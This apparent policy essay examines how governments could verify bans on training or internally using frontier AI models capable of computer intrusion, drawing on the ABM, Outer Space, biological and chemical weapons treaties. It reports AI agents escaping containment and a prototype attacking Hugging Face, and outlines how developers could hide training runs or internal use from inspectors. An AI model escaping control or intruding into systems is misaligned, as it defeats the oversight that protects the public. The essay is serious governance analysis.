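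Post-training is harder to detect. A developer could train a permitted model under full inspection, copy its parameters to an office with sixteen chips, and spend 18 days training it to break into computers. MIRI's draft would let governments request inspections at short notice, but it would also give a government five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected breach, which is long enough to move the two servers that hold those chips. Inspectors would do better to stop the parameters from leaving the monitored site. Scher and Thiergart think strong security could do this, and they regard it as one of the more promising ways to keep track of every copy of a model in use.

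### Whether internal use is harder to detect than training

Running a finished model takes little hardware if few people use it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. If the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, and the chips worked at a tenth of their training speed because generating text is less efficient, they would produce about 3,200 tokens a second, or 276 million a day. The team of ten engineers described earlier, using ten million tokens a day each, would need about a third of that.

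Internal use by a small team is much harder to detect than a large training run. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors would catch small-scale use of a frontier model, because it would fall within the sensors' margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reveal it, because so few people would need to know. Only the chip features and network taps might work, but nobody has yet made either secure enough.

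If a thousand engineers used the model at the same rate, they would need about 580 chips. Inspectors could find that many chips, and any of the engineers could become a whistleblower. But the developer would probably run the model in the same data centre that serves its customers. Inspectors would then have to establish which model produced each set of outputs and whether the outputs went to customers or staff, which they couldn't do by measuring power use.

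The most promising ways to stop secret training would not stop a company from using a forbidden model internally. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text for users but not the much larger volume of data that a big training run exchanges. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Internal use would still be possible because, like serving users, it involves sending only text.

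Much the same is true of inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but are impractical for training. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers make only these chips for perhaps ten years. Existing training chips would remain a problem. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, said in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that designers could also make the new chips run only approved models. That would cover internal use too, but someone would have to test each model's behaviour before approving it.

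### Evaluators inside the companies

A person inside a company can notice things that chip records would never show, such as engineers relying on a model that has failed its tests. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

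Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reported in November that frontier companies had begun giving independent evaluators the same access as staff to test their models, which is a real improvement on customer-level access. Before then, outsiders usually investigated only after an incident, as METR and Redwood did after the attack on Hugging Face.

But staff at an AI company do not see everything. Only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, so an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might not have known about it. To check a ban on internal use, an evaluator needs a complete list of models and checkpoints, records of who uses them and for what, and permission to report breaches outside the company. The evaluators also need to be checked. Regroup Playbook notes that companies want to audit models against a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists.

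*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would place independent examiners inside AI companies permanently, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in weapons factories rather than waiting for a weapon to misfire. Examiners placed by law can press a company harder than those it has invited.

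The American companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce how they plan to prevent models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", which resembles a red line against intrusion. But the companies will choose the auditor, so a foreign government would have little reason to accept the auditor's findings.

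Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Their claim is most convincing for rules about procedure, because an auditor can establish whether a company tested a model before giving it to staff, who approved it, and what happened when it failed. But a developer could follow every step correctly and still miss the dangerous behaviour, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Auditing procedure would make a ban on internal use easier to enforce, but someone would still have to test the models.

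### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its statement on the path to Astra. After an agent escaped on 20 September, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools.

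The public learned of each halt from OpenAI's announcements. There is no evidence that the announcements were false, but outsiders had no good way to check them. OpenAI's data centres kept serving customers, and a company can move chips from training to customer work without any change visible in satellite images. The August pause also covered only certain kinds of training, so evidence that some training continued would not have proved a breach.

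OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake, as it did in July when it thought it had stopped all work with the prototype's family of models. An evaluator inside the company could have compared the announcement with the list of jobs running on the company's chips. To check whether that list was complete, the evaluator would have needed the kind of accounting Baker and colleagues propose.

This matters more between rival states than it did in OpenAI's case. If the Chinese government announced a pause, the United States would have to decide whether to stop its own companies based on the announcement. A developer that kept training for two weeks on 100,000 H100s in violation of the pause could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half as much as the largest run in the table above.

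### Secrecy, espionage and abuse

Governments may refuse inspections because they would reveal too much. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and it is sharpest where armed forces or intelligence agencies use the same data centres. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could show compliance without exposing state or company secrets. This is a reasonable research goal, but it depends on devices that are not yet secure. Baker and colleagues argue more modestly that a list of data centres is less sensitive than the models inside them, which is already true today. There is a precedent for sharing such lists, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

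The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) thinks comparing AI with weapons is a mistake, because AI is a general-purpose technology and treaties that count and cap weapons do not suit it. This is a serious objection to a cap on training, which would also stop harmless models. It is weaker against a system that accounts for how chips were used without limiting how many a country may own. Inspectors would still have to examine a lot of harmless work to find any that is banned.

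Companies fear espionage partly because a monitoring device that copies all the data passing between their chips is what a spy would want to install. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine each device beforehand and strictly limit the information that can leave it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing the parameters of American models. If he is right, careful inspections would add less risk than companies fear. But a thief could run a stolen model on sixteen chips in another country, where inspecting the model's developer would not reveal it.

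Governments could also misuse their powers over chips. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that officials with wide discretion could shut down models from companies they dislike, and says the White House has already applied its evaluation framework unfairly. It calls for a clear threshold for intervention and a hearing before a judge. Baker and colleagues warn that some monitoring devices could also block a chip from working, and they would require several parties to approve any use of that power.

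Monitoring internal use is more open to abuse than monitoring training. Inspectors can check the size of a training run without reading anyone's messages. To find out whether ten engineers are using a forbidden model, they may need records of who asked which model for what, and they would have to monitor clusters small enough to belong to a university laboratory.

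## How arms treaties chose between banning development and banning deployment

Cold War negotiators faced much the same choice as the drafters of an AI red line. They could ban the deployment of a weapon, which satellites might see, or its development, which took place inside laboratories. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned some systems only at deployment and others from development onwards, so it helps to test two claims. Supporters of a deployment ban think states will keep to one even if they may lawfully build what they have promised not to deploy. Critics of a training ban think a ban on development is ineffective if nobody can check compliance.

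### Two kinds of ban in the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. They feared that if one side could defend its whole country, the other would build more missiles to get through. Article I therefore banned nationwide defences, and Article III allowed each side two small sites. According to a summary by NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, and the two had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each.

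Both countries could continue to develop and test fixed land-based defences at agreed test ranges. But in Article V they promised "not to develop, test, or deploy" systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.

The negotiators banned mobile systems at an earlier stage than fixed ones because a country could deploy them with less warning. A fixed defence needed enormous radars, which took years to build and which satellites could photograph. Mobile launchers needed little preparation on the ground, so a country with a working design and a production line could have fielded them quickly, and its rival would have struggled to count them. A developer can likewise put an AI model to work almost as soon as it is finished, so by the negotiators' reasoning a ban should apply before the model exists.

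But they also left research unrestricted, because a ban on it would have been very hard to verify. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, therefore had to tell the Senate where research ended and development began. He said the prohibition applied once "field testing is initiated on either a prototype or breadboard model" (a breadboard is a rough working assembly of the parts), so earlier laboratory work remained legal. He explained that one important reason for setting the limit there was that each country checked the treaty with its own satellites and other intelligence equipment, which could observe a test range but not the inside of a laboratory.

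Smith also told the senators that the Soviet delegation understood the word the same way. The Soviet negotiators seem to have accepted his definition, but the two sides never wrote it down as an agreed text. The Russian version of Article V uses a verb meaning "to create", which leaves it just as unclear whether a country has created a weapon that exists only in a laboratory.

Article V therefore banned development from the first stage outsiders could see. If drafters applied Smith's rule to AI today, they would struggle to find a starting point for the ban before public release. Monitoring chips could move that point back to the beginning of a large training run.

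### The dispute over Article V

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which included work on lasers and other weapons in space. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, introduced a "broad" interpretation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 6 October 1985, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. On this reading, Article V's ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of component that existed in 1972, so the United States could develop and test a laser in space, but would still have needed Soviet agreement to deploy one.

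Article II defined an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, treated that list as complete. He also relied on a statement attached to the treaty about future systems the parties might create using "other physical principles". He argued that if the parties expected to create such systems, they could not have banned their development. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, took the same position in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. Its argument did not depend on where one drew the line between development and later stages, but the paper mentioned testimony that would have allowed development right up to deployment.

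The negotiating record is strongly against the broad reading. In 1971 President Richard Nixon instructed the American delegation to seek a ban on mobile systems of every kind, including future ones. That September, the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the Soviet draft covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed it did. In December another American, Raymond Garthoff, proposed the word "currently" to make clear that the list in Article II only gave examples. The attached statement also has a simpler explanation, since both sides could lawfully develop lasers at fixed sites on land. Of the senior American negotiators, only Paul Nitze accepted the broad reading, and he had supported the traditional one as recently as May 1985.

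This dispute was more about which technologies the ban covered than about when development began. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it defined a model by today's methods or measured only the FLOP used in training. A definition based on what the system does would last longer but would be harder to apply.

The Reagan administration called its new reading fully justified but said it would keep to the traditional one for the time being. In 1987 Congress barred tests that went beyond the traditional reading. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Weighing the Evidence* that American scientists could not realistically test missile-tracking devices in space or experiment with ways to tell warheads from decoys. The foundation opposed the traditional reading, so its complaint is good evidence that the ban restrained the United States. But Congress enforced the ban, with access to the Pentagon's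 budget and test plans, and no Soviet legislature had similar power over Soviet laboratories.

The Pentagon also looked for ways around the ban. In 1988 it approved plans for Zenith Star, an experiment in which a powerful laser in orbit would attack rockets. It argued that this would not count as a test against missiles, partly because the rockets would accelerate downwards rather than upwards. An AI developer could use similar arguments to pass off useful work as exempt research. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser in 1989, suggested a better standard, which was whether Americans would object if they saw the Soviets carry out the same test. The drafters of an AI treaty could apply this standard to every exemption they propose.

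The limits on deployment held for thirty years, and neither country built a nationwide defence. The one clear Soviet violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but this one was far inland. American intelligence found it in 1983, while still under construction, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it.

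The United States gave the required six months' notice and withdrew in June 2002, ending the treaty. In a statement on the Acronym Institute's disarmament pages, President George W. Bush said the task was now to "develop and deploy" defences against limited missile attacks. Building a missile defence takes much longer than six months, so Russia still had years to respond. Under an AI deployment ban with the same notice period, a government could give notice and have a finished model ready to release on the day its obligations ended.

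### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains something close to a pure deployment ban. Article IV bars the parties from placing nuclear weapons in orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. They may still design a weapon for use in orbit, build it and store it beside a rocket.

Nobody has shown that any country has broken Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. This is some evidence that a deployment ban can hold, but the parties have given up little by complying. A warhead in orbit passes over its target only at intervals and is harder to maintain than one on the ground, and ground-based missiles can already reach the same targets. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a much stronger reason to deploy it than these countries have to put warheads in orbit.

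In the 1960s the Soviet Union also tested the limits of the article by developing a missile that would put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that this did not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests did not involve real nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union then deployed the missiles on the ground. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the two governments agreed to ban developing and testing such systems as well as deploying them, but that treaty never entered into force.

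A ban on weapons in orbit is hard to verify. Many countries can detect a launch, but they cannot see what is inside the satellite. The Outer Space Treaty lets its parties visit each other's installations on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect a satellite before launch or in orbit. Governments would have a similar problem with a released AI model.

In February 2024, American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, though it had not deployed one. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia opposed the deployment of nuclear weapons in space. Both statements could be true, because the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid developing such a weapon.

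The United States and Japan then drafted a Security Council resolution to support the treaty. It would have called on all countries not to develop or deploy nuclear weapons in space (Associated Press, *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*, 2024), which went further than Article IV. On 24 April, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (Kuramitsu, *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty*, 2024).

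Russia objected that the resolution was political and should have covered all weapons in space. The Council voted on an amendment Russia had proposed before voting on the main text, as Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) had said it would. On 20 May the Council rejected a separate Russian draft against all weapons in space, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention. Kuramitsu (2024), in *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*, gives the same result for Russia's attempt in April. Russia's objection may have been sincere, but it also let Russia avoid endorsing a rule against the project it was accused of.

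The American and Japanese draft resolution is consistent with the worry that, under a deployment ban, a government may lawfully finish a weapon and launch it before anyone can respond. It is weaker evidence for a ban on development, because it would not have created inspections. Russia could have voted for it and continued its work in secret.

### A development ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year as the ABM Treaty, has the kind of wording that supporters of a training ban want. Its parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as making vaccines.

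The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged uses of biological weapons, but negotiators dropped even that provision. Instead, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, did part of the work, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris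 Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The Soviet Union broke both treaties. Satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it could operate, but the biological programme continued for about fourteen years after the convention entered into force, until a defector exposed it. A secret training run would be hard to detect, like the biological programme, unless other governments could monitor the chips.

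The ban still had some effect. Most countries that joined have given no sign of breaking it. The Soviet Union had to hide its work, and once Pasechnik had revealed it, Britain and the United States could demand access on the grounds that the programme was illegal. But the convention failed to stop a government willing to cheat from gaining an advantage over those that complied. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it had nothing equivalent to the new Soviet ones.

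Exemptions for defensive work also caused trouble. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how it worked. American officials called the project defensive, and it probably was, but another government would have struggled to distinguish it from weapons development. Outsiders would have similar difficulty telling whether an AI developer had trained an intrusive model to study it or to deploy it.

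Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. AI companies now also cite the risk to their secrets when they argue against inspections of their own work.

### From banning the use of gas to banning its production

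With chemical weapons, governments started by banning use. At the 1925 conference in Geneva, the United States first proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected because they could not have bought what their neighbours could make. The conference instead adopted a protocol against using gas and germs in war. Countries without leading AI companies might similarly object to a deployment ban, because it would leave the most capable models with the states that host their developers.

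The Geneva Protocol did not forbid its parties to develop, make or store gas, and many reserved the right to use it in retaliation. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the protocol. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain held large stocks of gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Unlike Ethiopia, each could retaliate in kind, and fear of retaliation probably restrained them at least as much as the protocol did.

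The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned every stage, from development and production to stockpiling and use, and required the parties to destroy their stocks. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023, the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors under an AI treaty could not confirm the deletion of a model as convincingly.

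Political change made these inspections possible. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its territory for decades, but in 1987 it accepted the principle of mandatory short-notice inspections for chemical weapons. That year it also signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Harack and colleagues say was made possible by new ways to verify missiles. The United States had proposed chemical inspections anywhere and at any time, but it retreated from this position in 1991, partly to protect its own secret sites. Governments may likewise support intrusive AI inspections at first, then retreat to protect their own military data centres.

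Even this convention checks production much better than development. Inspectors visit declared sites and ordinary chemical plants, but they can easily miss a small laboratory designing a new poison. The OPCW's investigators also concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin in 2017, more than three years after Syria joined and declared its stocks. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has.

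### Comparing breakout times

A country that violated the ABM Treaty would have needed years of visible work to build a nationwide defence. In 1988 the Pentagon's SDI office estimated that the Soviet Union could not finish building one with thousands of interceptors until after 2000, even if the treaty ended at once. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Rule | What a party could already have | Time to the forbidden advantage | What others would see |
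|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty limit on fixed defences | One small site and tested components | More than ten years for a large system | Radars under construction |
| Outer Space Treaty | A finished weapon and a rocket | Days or weeks | The launch, but not what it carried |
| Geneva Protocol | Shells filled with gas | Hours | The attack |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Vaccine plants and samples of germs | Weeks or months | Possibly nothing |
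| AI deployment ban | A finished model | Hours or days | A public release; possibly nothing if access is private |
| AI cap on training | Chips, data and smaller models | Months for a new frontier model | A large run, if inspectors monitor the chips |

A ban can prevent a violation only if others have time to notice and act before the violator gets what it wants. A deployment ban leaves them almost no time, because the violator already has a finished model.

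Under a cap on training, the extra time is useful only if governments can detect a run that breaks it. If a run takes three months and other governments need one month to respond, they have two months to find it. If inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing the run each month, the chance that they find it in time is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If the monthly chance is only 5%, the figure falls to 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, and the violator would usually finish the model before anyone acted.

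An unverified training ban could also be worse than a deployment ban for the countries that obey it. If several countries have finished models and one breaks a deployment ban, the others can release theirs within days. The threat of that response might deter a violation, as the fear of retaliation seems to have done with gas, though matching a dangerous release would add to the danger. Under a training ban, the countries that complied would have no such model and would need months to train one. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A company that trained in secret while its competitors complied could gain a lead of similar length.

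The ABM Treaty allowed its parties to hedge against this danger. While it was in force, the United States continued to develop decoys and other ways to get its missiles past a Soviet defence, in case the Soviet Union broke out of the treaty. Parties to a training ban could similarly prepare defences, such as more secure software, against the forbidden models. These defences could reduce a cheat's advantage but would not remove it.

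How long a violator needs to break out of a training ban also depends on what the ban covers. If it caps large runs, a violator has to train a new frontier model almost from scratch. If it prohibits only training for computer intrusion, a violator could retrain a permitted model of the same size, which would take 1,000 chips about seven hours at the speeds assumed earlier. This narrower ban may give hardly more warning than a deployment ban. A developer allowed to keep a checkpoint that already intrudes needs no training at all. The biological and chemical conventions forbid retaining weapons as well as making them for the same reason.

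### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The ABM Treaty could limit each side to 100 launchers because each launcher was a separate object that cost a lot to build. The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on quantities. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research or medicine do not have to declare their production, since an army would need far more. No number of copies of an AI model is small enough to ignore in this way, because a developer can copy the model's parameters in hours at almost no cost, and a single copy is enough to make more.

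Civilian demand makes a ban on AI harder to maintain than a ban on weapons. Missile interceptors have no private buyers, and companies lost little when governments limited them. Chemical weapons are a closer comparison, because many poisons and their ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. The chemical industry helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention and accepted inspections, but it gave up almost no profitable products. AI companies would have to give up or delay some of their most valuable products, and they would have a reason to dispute every definition of what is banned.

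An AI developer also doesn't need a test range. Engineers had to test an interceptor outdoors, so Smith could start the ban at a visible point. An AI developer can test an intrusive model on a simulated network in the data centre where it trained the model, and outsiders may notice nothing unless the model escapes, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

A missile defence has to stand near what it protects, and it deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. An AI model, by contrast, can write software, design its successor or steal secrets without anyone outside the company knowing that it exists. The company therefore gains from a violation long before a satellite or a foreign customer could find any evidence of it.
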